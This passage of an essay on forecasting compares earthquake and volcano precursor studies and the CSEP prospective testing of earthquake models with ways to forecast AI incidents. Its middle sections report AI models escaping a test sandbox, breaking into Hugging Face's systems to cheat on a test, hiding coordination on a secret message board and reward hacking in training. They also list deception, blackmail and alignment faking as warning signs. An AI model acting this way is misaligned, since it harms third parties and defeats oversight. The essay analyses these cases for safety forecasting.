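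Even if the signal were confirmed, forecasters could not yet use it to issue warnings. Bletery and Nocquet can see it only in the combined data and cannot tell whether it comes from all the earthquakes or only some. Their 0.3% is the chance that noise would produce such a rise in the combined data from 90 earthquakes, not the false alarm rate on a single fault. Faults also often slip slowly without a large earthquake following.

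### Haicheng, Tangshan and silent volcanoes

People have occasionally acted on a precursor in time. In early February 1975, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area around Haicheng in north-eastern China, growing stronger over about a day. Local officials told people to leave their homes, and on the evening of 4 February a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck. About 2,000 people died, some of them from fire or cold in makeshift shelters. Many more would have died if everyone had been indoors.

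In July 1976, less than 18 months later, a slightly larger earthquake destroyed the city of Tangshan, about 400 km away. There were no foreshocks (smaller earthquakes that come before a larger one nearby), and officials gave no warning. The official death toll was about 242,000.

The success at Haicheng was real, but it doesn't show that foreshocks are a reliable warning. Only about one earthquake in 20 is followed by a larger one nearby within a week, and a foreshock can't be told apart from an ordinary small earthquake at the time. An unusually intense swarm may justify more concern, but officials who evacuated for every swarm would cause many false alarms and would still have missed Tangshan. A large foreshock preceded the 2011 Tohoku earthquake by 51 hours, and the main earthquake still came as a surprise.

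Volcanoes usually give more warning than faults, but some do not. *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions* (Stix, de Moor and Aiuppa, 2025) examines six volcanoes that had erupted suddenly in the previous decade or so. Forecasters missed five of the six eruptions because the signs were absent, faint or unclear at the time. At some volcanoes, researchers cannot find clear signs even in hindsight.

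Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, erupted in December 2019 while tourists were at the crater, and 22 people died. For more than two weeks beforehand, instruments had recorded bursts of shaking at shorter and shorter intervals. Stix and colleagues describe how fitting a straight line to these intervals and extending it to zero gives the time of the eruption to within about ten hours. The same method comes within three to five hours for an eruption in 2016.

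Both results are impressive, but they are hindcasts, meaning estimates made after the eruption. To use the method as a warning, volcanologists would need to count how often the gaps shrank and no eruption followed. They would also have to decide in advance which bursts to include, since small changes at the start of a line can move its end by days.

Officials do not always need a precise forecast to act. At Poás volcano in Costa Rica, the gas emissions changed sharply in early April 2017, and the authorities closed the national park on 9 April. Five days later an eruption threw rocks onto the visitors' viewing platform. Nobody had forecast the eruption's time or size, but the strong gas at the crater was reason enough to keep tourists away.

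### Warning shots

People discussing AI use several terms for an event that reveals a danger. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) strictly defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that makes people more worried about later ones. A fire alarm is an event that lets everyone know it is now socially acceptable to act, and it need not involve any harm. Most people use "warning shot" more loosely, for near misses as well as disasters.

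A warning shot may alarm people but be no more common before a catastrophe than at other times, in which case it is not a precursor. A real precursor could also go unnoticed.

An AI that hid its intentions until it was sure of winning would give no warning shot. But companies now replace their models so often that a model with aims of its own might have to act early or lose its chance. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so a model might overestimate its ability to take over, try, and fail publicly.

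The best-known candidate so far came in July 2026, when some OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot", as does Nate Soares, quoted in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026).

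Soares and OpenAI draw different lessons from the incident. Soares wants companies to stop making models smarter, which he thinks will probably take global cooperation. OpenAI plans stronger safeguards and says it will slow capability growth when it needs to. The incident is good evidence that current models can get past technical controls and take harmful actions that nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, since the models were trying to cheat on a test and there is no sign that they were seeking lasting power.

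### Incidents without denominators

Looking back, OpenAI found several earlier warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about related activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner.

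To judge fairly whether the staff should have stopped the test, we would need to know how many similar alerts they received that spring and how many were harmless. Ignoring the alert was a serious mistake if they saw one like it a year, but if they saw fifty a week, the better criticism may be that the company's monitoring gave them no way to pick out the dangerous ones.

OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Rewards in training then reinforced this behaviour. This is a plausible cause, but OpenAI found the rise with a monitor it had improved after learning from the investigation which kinds of behaviour to look for. A rise found this way is a good candidate for a precursor. To find out whether it is one, investigators would need to run the same monitor on other training runs, including ones that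 led to no incident.

OpenAI did report a denominator for one finding. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those the agents discussed on the hidden message board they had set up, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. This is still a retrospective result from one incident, and discussing a task is not the same as breaking into a company. But it suggests checking, before a test begins, whether the models have any honest way to succeed.

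People also list many other behaviours as warning signs, including deception, blackmail in artificial scenarios, pretending to share the developers' goals, and agents taking on goals from one another. Most such lists give examples but omit how many times models had the opportunity to do the same thing and didn't. If companies reported 10 escapes in a million test runs one year and 20 in ten million the next, the number of escapes would have doubled, but the rate would have fallen by four-fifths.

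Changes in reporting make the numbers harder still to interpret. In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Such incidents may have suddenly become common, or companies may have started looking for them or become more willing to admit them. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

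Booth explains that laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI did not have to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Seismologists can learn from small earthquakes because their instruments record nearly all of them above a certain size. Lists of AI incidents leave out an unknown share of the small events, which would be the most useful for estimating how often incidents happen.

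### Would a warning shot slow the race?

Many people hope that a warning shot would persuade governments to regulate AI before anything worse happens. AI Impacts describes 12 cases from other fields, and some fit this hope. Two years after scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, governments agreed a treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, a referendum led Italy to close its nuclear plants, and countries agreed two treaties on nuclear accidents.

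The response to an event often had little to do with how much harm it caused. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, caused too little harm to measure, but it reinforced a turn against nuclear power that had already begun in the United States. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions and may have started in a laboratory, yet it led to no significant change in policy on risky virus research. The cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops, but European opposition to those crops rose sharply around the same time.

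This list also has the usual fault of a retrospective search. People remember events that changed policy, so accidents that changed nothing are less likely to appear on it. The list shows that a warning shot can lead to strong regulation, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. Let V be the value of safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

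Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A catastrophe harms both rivals equally, whoever causes it. D therefore cancels out when a rival compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deploying costs 10, and AGI has an even chance of being safe. Each rival will deploy once the prize is worth more than 20. If each would lose 50 in a catastrophe, deploying is worth the risk only when the prize is above 70. Between 20 and 70, they race even though the leader expects a net loss. Suppose both come to believe after a warning shot that they would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. The prize would then have to be above 120 to justify the risk, but they would still deploy once it is above 20.

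It can even speed them up. If each rival thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and the other's only 40%, it has an extra reason to deploy first. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 50, each will deploy once the prize is worth more than 10, and if it counts as a loss of 100, each will deploy for any prize.

The result depends heavily on what people learn from the warning shot. Tan assumes it raises their estimate of D, but an AI escaping from its developers might instead lower their estimate of π. In the first example, if π fell from 50% to 25%, the rivals would wait until the prize was worth 40 instead of 20. Tan also assumes that a rival who waits cannot make the other safer or slower. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which cooperation can be stable before the race begins if a catastrophe would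 do enough harm.

The model also allows for a useful government response. If a warning shot led governments to make developers liable for unsafe deployment, or to share the benefits of AGI, that would change the payoffs and therefore the race. If the benefits were split equally, developers would gain no advantage by deploying first. The model is therefore a good reason not to expect fear alone to slow companies down, but it doesn't estimate how likely governments are to act.

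After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed its Astra model, which it has since released. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. The incident slowed OpenAI for a while, but neither response changed the incentives that Tan describes.

### What an AI precursor would have to specify

To turn a warning sign into a precursor that others can test, researchers would have to write down several things before they know the outcome:

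- the behaviour that counts as the signal, and the version of the monitor that will measure it;
- the models and training runs that they will check, including those where nothing seems wrong;
- the event that the signal is supposed to come before, and how soon it should follow;
- the probability of that event with the signal and without it.

For example, a developer might state that if its monitor flags attempts to get around restrictions in more than 1% of a model's training tasks, that model has a 20% chance of breaking into an outside system within 90 days, compared with 2% for other models. These numbers are invented, but anyone with the records could check a claim like this. If 14 flagged models in a row caused no such incident, the 20% figure would be doubtful, because the chance of that happening would be only 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, if the cases were independent.

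If the developer's staff stop every flagged model, the absence of incidents would not show that the signal was wrong. They could still count attempted break-ins that a safeguard blocked, as long as they decided in advance what counts as an attempt.

AI companies can record nearly everything their models do in testing and can run a new monitor on the old logs of every model, so they could calculate the false alarm rates that earthquake studies often lack. Looking back can therefore help to find precursors of escapes, cheating and other incidents that have already happened many times, provided that developers then test those precursors on new models. It cannot find precursors of AI takeover, because no takeover has happened.

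## Earthquake forecasts scored against the future

To find out whether a pattern from the past is real, researchers have to predict what will happen next and then wait. In 1985, seismologists made a single prediction of this kind for a stretch of fault in California. Since 2007, an international collaboration has automatically run hundreds of competing models and scored their forecasts against later earthquakes. The automated tests have produced far more evidence, but some of their results depend heavily on the scoring rule.

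### One prediction at Parkfield

Parkfield is a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck nearby in 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, and two more probably came just before a great earthquake in 1857. The average gap was about 22 years. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes started at the same place and ruptured the fault in the same direction, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock.

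Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, concluded that this stretch of fault keeps producing the same "characteristic" earthquake. To predict the next one, they numbered the past earthquakes and fitted a straight line to their dates:

date = 1836.2 + 21.71 × n

The 1857 earthquake was the first in the series and the 1966 earthquake was the sixth, so the seventh was due around the start of 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years either way. Bakun and Lindh predicted that it would happen before 1993.

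They left the 1934 earthquake out of the fit because it came about a decade early. To explain the early date, they proposed that stress builds at a steady rate until the fault has to break. Under this model, a smaller earthquake nearby can set the fault off early, but the characteristic earthquake can never be late. This is plausible physics, but they adopted it after seeing which date didn't fit, and it made the prediction look much more precise. With 1934 included, the same calculation gives 1983, with a 95% interval of about 17 years either way.

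The USGS set up a dense network of instruments to record the build-up. Some could detect a change of one part in a billion in the volume of the surrounding rock, and lasers measured distances of several kilometres to within about a millimetre. An irrigation pipe that crossed the fault had broken about nine hours before the 1966 earthquake, which gave some reason to expect a precursor.

The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the predicted period ended. Even the wider interval had ended at about the start of 2000. The instruments were still running, and *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) reports no obvious precursors. This is better evidence than most of the precursor studies offer, because the researchers chose the place and installed the instruments beforehand. But it comes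 from only one earthquake, so it cannot rule out fainter signals or precursors on other faults.

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 2004 earthquake differed from the predicted one in character as well as timing. They consider the prediction too vague in several respects to count as a prediction, and they think an earthquake fitting its general description could easily have happened by chance.

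A rough calculation supports them on the last point. If magnitude 6 earthquakes struck Parkfield at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of one between August 1985 and the end of 1992 would be about 29%. Under the prediction, it was about 95%. A success would have been only about three times as probable under the prediction as under chance. The failure was about 14 times as probable under chance as under the prediction (71% against 5%), so it was more informative than a success would have been.

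Official hazard calculations continued to use the characteristic earthquake model after the failure, in modified versions that let neighbouring stretches of fault affect each other and allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. These changes may well be realistic, but every extra adjustable setting gives the model another way to fit an earthquake that would otherwise count against it. Jackson and Kagan point out that this makes the model harder to refute.

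### Forecasts that nobody can adjust

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) tries to prevent arguments of this kind by settling the terms beforehand. According to Bayona (2024), it has run testing centres in California, Japan, Italy, New Zealand and China, which have hosted more than 440 models. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, describe how the California experiment worked:

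1. The organisers drew a boundary around the state and divided the area into cells of 0.1 degrees (7,682 of them) and the possible earthquakes into 51 magnitude bands.
2. They chose one earthquake catalogue, which supplied the models with data and later served as the record of what happened.
3. Research groups handed over computer code instead of forecasts. The testing centre installed the code, checked that it worked and ran it every day without the researchers' involvement.
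4. At midnight, each model calculated how many earthquakes to expect in every cell and magnitude band over the next 24 hours. It could use any earthquake recorded up to then, but its settings stayed as they were when its authors submitted it.

Once the experiment had begun, therefore, nobody could drop an inconvenient date as Bakun and Lindh did with 1934. This strictness also kept mistakes in place. One model's code produced a long-term earthquake rate more than 4,000 times the rate its authors had published, and the testing centre went on running it. The centre also lost some forecasts to system failures and retired one model because of a software licence.

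Most of the models combine a steady background rate with aftershocks. The best-known type is ETAS (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence), which treats earthquakes a little like infections, since each one can trigger others:

expected rate = background rate + Σ (contribution of each past earthquake)

A past earthquake contributes more to the forecast if it was large, recent and close by. STEP (Short-Term Earthquake Probability), another common type of model, also adjusts its aftershock estimates to each sequence as data come in. Agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States use these kinds of models for public forecasts, so the experiment tested tools that people already rely on.

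### Eleven years in California

Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) scored 27 models in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. The models ran for various parts of the period from August 2007 to August 2018 and produced 51,625 next-day forecasts. During that period, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above occurred. The main results cover 21 of the models, because the other six forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above.

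| Test | What a model had to match | Models that passed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Number, Poisson version | Total number of earthquakes | 2 |
| Number, negative binomial version | The same total, with more variation allowed | 20 |
| Location | Cells where earthquakes happened | 15 |
| Magnitude, standard version | Mix of small and large earthquakes | 21 |
| Magnitude, stricter version | The same mix | 20 |

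The headline result is that about 95% of the models passed on number, two-thirds on location and 95% on magnitude.

The location test uses each day with at least one earthquake. If a model expects λ earthquakes in a cell, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), and the probability of none is e^(−λ). Bayona and colleagues took the probability of what actually happened in each cell and added up the logarithms to score the day. They then used the model's forecast to simulate 10,000 possible days and calculated the share that scored lower than the real one. If the forecasts are right, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many days.

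This comparison exposes two opposite faults. A STEP model concentrated its forecasts in too few cells, so real earthquakes often fell where it had given them little chance. In the first week of the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence in 2010, almost none of its simulations scored lower than the real earthquakes. An early ETAS model spread its forecasts too widely, and 99% of its simulations scored lower than the real earthquakes. A model that gets this result in one sequence after another is too vague, even though the result may look excellent.

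The magnitude result is less impressive than it seems, because nearly all the models take their mix of magnitudes from the same rule, a tenfold drop in the number of earthquakes for each one-unit increase in magnitude, and so tend to pass together. The standard test is also weak, and *Exploring new statistical metrics to evaluate the magnitude distribution* describes an alternative that did better in every simulated case. The only model to fail this stricter test was a version of STEP that forecast more earthquakes between magnitudes 6 and 7 than the rule implies. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or above happened in its region while it was running. This is only weak evidence against the model, because such earthquakes are rare and it ran for only a few years.

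### From two passes to twenty

The number test produced the most striking difference. Its original version uses the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a given average rate. If a model expects λ earthquakes, the probability of exactly k is:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The standard deviation of the earthquake count is the square root of the expected count. One ETAS model forecast about 678 earthquakes over 11 years, which gives a standard deviation of 26. If the model was right, the total had a 95% probability of falling between about 627 and 729. The model failed the test because only 579 earthquakes occurred. A STEP model forecast about 254 earthquakes in a smaller region over eight years, and it passed because the actual count, 246, was within its 95% range.

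But earthquakes come in clusters rather than independently, so totals vary much more than the Poisson distribution allows. The California region had 83 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above in the 1990s and 40 between 2011 and 2020 (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022, *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*). If each decade had a Poisson average of about 60, a total as high as 83 or as low as 40 would be very unusual.

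The negative binomial distribution can have the same average as a Poisson distribution but a larger variance. In the 2026 evaluation, Bayona and colleagues estimated the variance from how much past earthquake totals had varied. The ETAS model that forecast 678 earthquakes passes with the resulting standard deviation of about 51, roughly twice the Poisson figure. Only one of the 21 models still failed, because it forecast far too few earthquakes. Kagan and Jackson, the critics of the Parkfield prediction, developed that model, and Bayona and colleagues recommend checking its code.

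The wider test is more realistic but easier to pass. *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya* (Schoenberg and Schorlemmer) warns that tests of this kind are misleading for comparing models, because a poor model with a lot of variation can look better than a more accurate one with less. A correct total can also hide errors that cancel out. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (Bayona, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) found, in preliminary results for 11 of the models, that most forecast too many earthquakes in quiet periods and too few during active sequences. The size of the error may be more helpful to someone who plans to use the forecasts than whether a model passed. Nine of the 21 models came within 20% of the true total.

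In the abstract of the preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, about a quarter of the models passed the number test, meaning they were consistent with the number of earthquakes. In the published abstract, about 95% did, while the figures for location and magnitude stayed the same.

The published figure comes from the negative binomial test, since 20 out of 21 is 95%. The preprint's figure of a quarter is harder to explain. Two passes out of 21 would be about 10%, so it must reflect a different set of models, a different criterion or different calculations. Seismologists had described the negative binomial test by 2010, and Bayona and colleagues had already applied both versions of the test to the models for larger earthquakes in the preprint's supplementary material. They report both results in the published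 paper, so there is no sign that they hid the less favourable one.

The experiment's design still had a gap, because not all of the scoring was fixed in advance. CSEP fixed the forecasts before the earthquakes happened, but not which number test would provide the main result. The scoring method for locations was also new in 2022, four years after the last forecast. With the same forecasts and earthquakes, one reasonable scoring choice gives a pass rate of 10% and another gives 95%.

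Each model supplied only an expected number of earthquakes for every cell and magnitude band, so the scorers had to decide how much variation to allow. The organisers could have avoided much of the problem by requiring a probability for each possible total, which would have left that decision to the modellers. The rules would still need to cover counts higher than any a model had simulated. In *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025), the results depend significantly on how the scorers treat such counts.

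### The days of the large earthquakes

Bayona and colleagues also found that every forecast was too low on the days of the magnitude 6.5 Ferndale and magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquakes in 2010, the Brawley swarm in 2012 and the magnitude 6.8 Mendocino earthquake in 2014. Each model had calculated its forecast at midnight, before the main activity began, and most had no basis for forecasting unusual activity.

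Even perfect forecasts could look bad on days chosen this way. Suppose a model correctly gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large earthquake on each of 4,000 days, or about 11 years. There will be about four large earthquakes, and the forecast will seem far too low on each of those days. The result therefore doesn't show that the models' long-run rates are wrong, but it does show that none of the models could pick out the earthquake days from thousands of others, which is what most people would want from an earthquake forecast.

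The models did much better once a sequence had started. In the two weeks after three of the four events, more than 80% of the models were consistent with the daily number of earthquakes. After El Mayor–Cucapah, the forecasts were too low for the first two days, and then an ETAS model and a STEP model caught up. The models were not designed for swarms like Brawley, which are clusters with no single main earthquake. They forecast no more than five earthquakes above the threshold on Brawley's first day, and nine happened, but their forecasts for the following days were good.

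### Choosing what to beat

Passing a test shows only that a forecast is compatible with what happened. CSEP therefore also measures how far each model improves on a reference model:

information gain = (log score of model − log score of reference) / number of cells with earthquakes

The logarithms are natural, so a gain of 1 means the model gave about 2.7 times as much probability to what happened, on average, for each cell with an earthquake.

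The reference in California was a map by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, which smooths the locations of past small earthquakes and gives the same forecast every day. Between January 2009 and September 2010, which included the Ferndale and El Mayor–Cucapah sequences, the best two models had gains of nearly 5.85 over this map, equivalent to about 350 times as much probability per cell. Over a few months in 2012, which included the Brawley swarm, the best gain was only about 0.8 and was not statistically significant.

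These gains are real, but after a large earthquake almost any model that accounts for aftershocks will beat a map that never changes. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) recommends comparing new models with the best existing ones, currently ETAS, to show how much they add to what forecasters already have. Such comparisons are particularly important for machine learning. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark for machine-learning models that had no strong reference model, left out the largest earthquake sequence and let information from the test period leak into training.

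Comparisons are most useful when two models differ in only one way, because forecasters can then attribute a better score to that difference. Two of the ETAS models were identical except that one spread the locations of past earthquakes less widely. That model did significantly better between 2013 and 2016, which is good evidence that the change helped.

### Winners in hindsight

The clearest case for waiting comes from an attempt to improve on the Helmstetter map. It had won an earlier five-year experiment in California, from 2006 to 2010, against models that used other kinds of data, such as the slow deformation of the ground and the rate at which faults slip. It seemed reasonable to expect that a combination would do better still. After that experiment, researchers built hybrid models by multiplying the map's forecast by a correction:

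hybrid rate = map's rate × exp(a + corrections from other models)

They fitted the constant a, and two more numbers for each added model, to the region's 31 earthquakes of 2006–2010, 22 of which were in southern California. In hindsight, most of the hybrids beat the map, five of them by a statistically significant margin. The best added model, based on ground deformation, brought a gain of more than 0.5 per earthquake in southern California, or over 1.6 times as much probability. They had already applied a standard penalty for the number of settings they fitted.

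Bayona, Savran and colleagues then scored 16 of the hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above from 2011 to 2020. None did significantly better than the map alone, which the researchers attribute to corrections that fit one five-year period but not the next. In southern California, the hybrids forecast about 44 earthquakes for the decade, but only 13 or 16 happened, depending on the exact region.

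The advantage that had looked significant in hindsight disappeared, although forty earthquakes are too few to rule out a small improvement from the added data. The penalty for extra settings was a sensible precaution, but it could not replace testing the model on earthquakes that happened after it was fitted.

Combining models sometimes works. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer expected complex averages of several models to do well in hindsight but rarely in advance, because bad models spoil the mixture. In the next-day California experiment, however, two simple averages were the most informative models between 2013 and 2016. Two other averages weighted their component models by past performance and did no better than one of those components alone. Reliably telling the good averages from the bad ones required testing them on new earthquakes.

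A ten-year experiment in Italy that began in 2010 produced more stable results. *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues) found that the best models used more than a century of earthquake records and information about faults. The rankings changed little over time, so ten years may be enough to separate better models from worse ones in Italy. *Prospective CSEP Evaluation of 1‐Day, 3‐Month, and 5‐Yr Earthquake Forecasts for Italy* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) had reached a similar conclusion about the best five-year models.

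None of the Italian models adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space, though those that used fault information came closer. A stable ranking can therefore show which available model is best even when all of them are wrong in an important way.

### Scoring the few that matter

Even a model that wins such a test may be of little help with the largest earthquakes. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer's main complaint is that the usual scores give every earthquake the same weight. The standard measure of fit is:

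L = Σ ln λᵢ − ∫ λ

The first term rewards a model for giving high rates at the times and places where earthquakes happened, and the second penalises it for giving high rates everywhere. A magnitude 4 earthquake counts as much as a magnitude 7 that destroys a city, so small earthquakes, which are far more common, largely determine which model scores best.

Most versions of the ETAS earthquake model choose each earthquake's magnitude at random, regardless of what came before. They can forecast a higher chance of a large earthquake where there are many small ones, but they cannot identify places where the next earthquake is unusually likely to be large. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer think most versions are barely better at forecasting the largest earthquakes than a model in which earthquakes happen at random. They cite a study of simulated earthquakes in which ETAS could forecast only about 20%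 of the largest ones.

They propose a different score for these:

Q = average forecast rate for the largest 5% of earthquakes / average forecast rate overall

If a model's rates at the times and places of the largest earthquakes are 50 times its average rate, Q is 50. A model that gives the same rate everywhere scores about 1. Because Q divides by the model's average rate, raising all of the forecasts does not improve the score.

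*Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025) applies this score to the California models, along with a version of the logarithmic score that weights each earthquake by its potency (the area of fault that slipped times the distance it slipped). A version of STEP came first in 2012, second in 2014 and last in 2017. The paper's opening summary ranks STEP slightly ahead of ETAS, but its main results put ETAS ahead in most cases.

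The scores fluctuate because so few earthquakes count toward them. In 2014, only three of California's 44 earthquakes were in the largest 5%, and in 2017 only one of 18 was. The grant report also includes a proof that Q has an extremely high variance for its size. Weighting by potency has the same difficulty. The El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake released about four times as much energy as the next largest of the 597, so a score weighted this way depends mostly on a single sequence, which brings back the problem of judging a forecast by one event.

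Schoenberg and Schorlemmer would therefore test models across the whole world, which has enough large earthquakes. But a global grid with cells the same size as those used for California has more than 6.4 million cells, and so few earthquakes fall in them that the tests often cannot reject even uninformative models. They suggest using large cells where earthquakes are rare and small cells where they are common. I think they're right that equal weighting doesn't measure what matters for public safety, but weighted scores will need many more large earthquakes before they can replace it.

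CSEP's practical influence has been limited for a related reason. California's official earthquake forecast uses the Helmstetter map as one option for background earthquakes, but most of the estimated danger comes from large earthquakes on known faults. As far as Schoenberg and Schorlemmer know, CSEP has never influenced the part of the forecast that covers those earthquakes. CSEP has not come close to achieving all its founders hoped for, though they still consider it well worthwhile, because without it seismologists would keep proposing models that work only in hindsight.

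### Rules that AI forecasters could copy

AI forecasters could adopt much of this design. To forecast how often AI agents break into computer systems without permission, they would first need an agreed definition of a break-in, a scale of severity and an independent register of incidents, equivalent to the earthquake catalogue. The register is the hardest part, since developers don't have to report most incidents. Without it, a forecaster could always argue about whether an event counted.

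Forecasters would submit a procedure instead of a one-off opinion, and an outside body would run it every week for every major AI developer. Forecasting tournaments about AI already fix their questions and deadlines, but weekly forecasts would also cover the many weeks in which nothing happens, which would reveal false alarms as well as misses. The procedure could take in new information, such as the number of agents in use or the latest safety test results, as long as the rule for using it stayed the same. A forecaster who wanted to change the rule could enter the new version separately and leave the old one running.

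The organisers should settle the scoring before the first forecast, including which result they will report as the main one. AI incidents are likely to come in clusters, because every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a Poisson test would probably be too strict for them as well. Each forecast should therefore give a probability for every possible number of incidents, and never zero for a number that could occur. This would prevent a developer that expected five incidents and had 15 from deciding afterwards that its forecast had allowed for 15.

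The reference model should also be hard to beat. If the number of agents doubles every few months, a forecast that incidents will increase adds little. A better reference would multiply last quarter's incident rate per agent by the current number of agents, and forecasters would have to beat this estimate to show skill. The organisers could publish a second score that gives more weight to severe incidents, as long as they stated how few incidents it depended on.

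If there were several hundred incidents a year, a test like this could identify the better forecasters quite quickly. Speed matters because a ranking that took ten years to establish, as in Italy, would describe AI systems that nobody used any more. CSEP's design therefore works well for frequent AI incidents, provided that someone keeps a reliable register, but it does not work for AI takeover. The California models got most of their score from aftershocks and gave no special warning of the main earthquakes. An AI forecaster could likewise have an excellent record on everyday break-ins without being able to tell whether a takeover was coming.

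## Scored forecasts about AI

Nobody has yet run a test like CSEP's on AI break-ins, but several groups have published forecasts about AI and scored them later. Most of these forecasts were about how capable AI would become. Some forecasters had also estimated the probability of a global catastrophe, so researchers could check whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried.

### The 2022 tournament

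The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range questions) worked through four stages. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in the following few years to the risk of extinction.

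By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
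| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, so their Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

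One such miss doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 44. But the superforecasters underestimated AI on all four questions. The experts did too, though they gave the actual results 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they may amount to a single observation, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If the results were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied, and would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

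Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

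### Were the worried forecasters more accurate?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore gives little reason to favor either low or high estimates of extinction risk.

However, the tournament could have missed a modest relationship between forecasting skill and risk estimates, though it would probably have shown a strong one. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may be a poor guide to someone's judgement of AI takeover. Luck also has a large effect on a score from so few questions. If luck accounts for half the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.2 × √0.5 = 0.14, slightly below the 0.15 or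 so needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level with 169 participants.

A later survey had a similar result. The research group Epoch AI helped analyse forecasts that 421 people had made about AI in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They predicted most test scores well a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. They were further off on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

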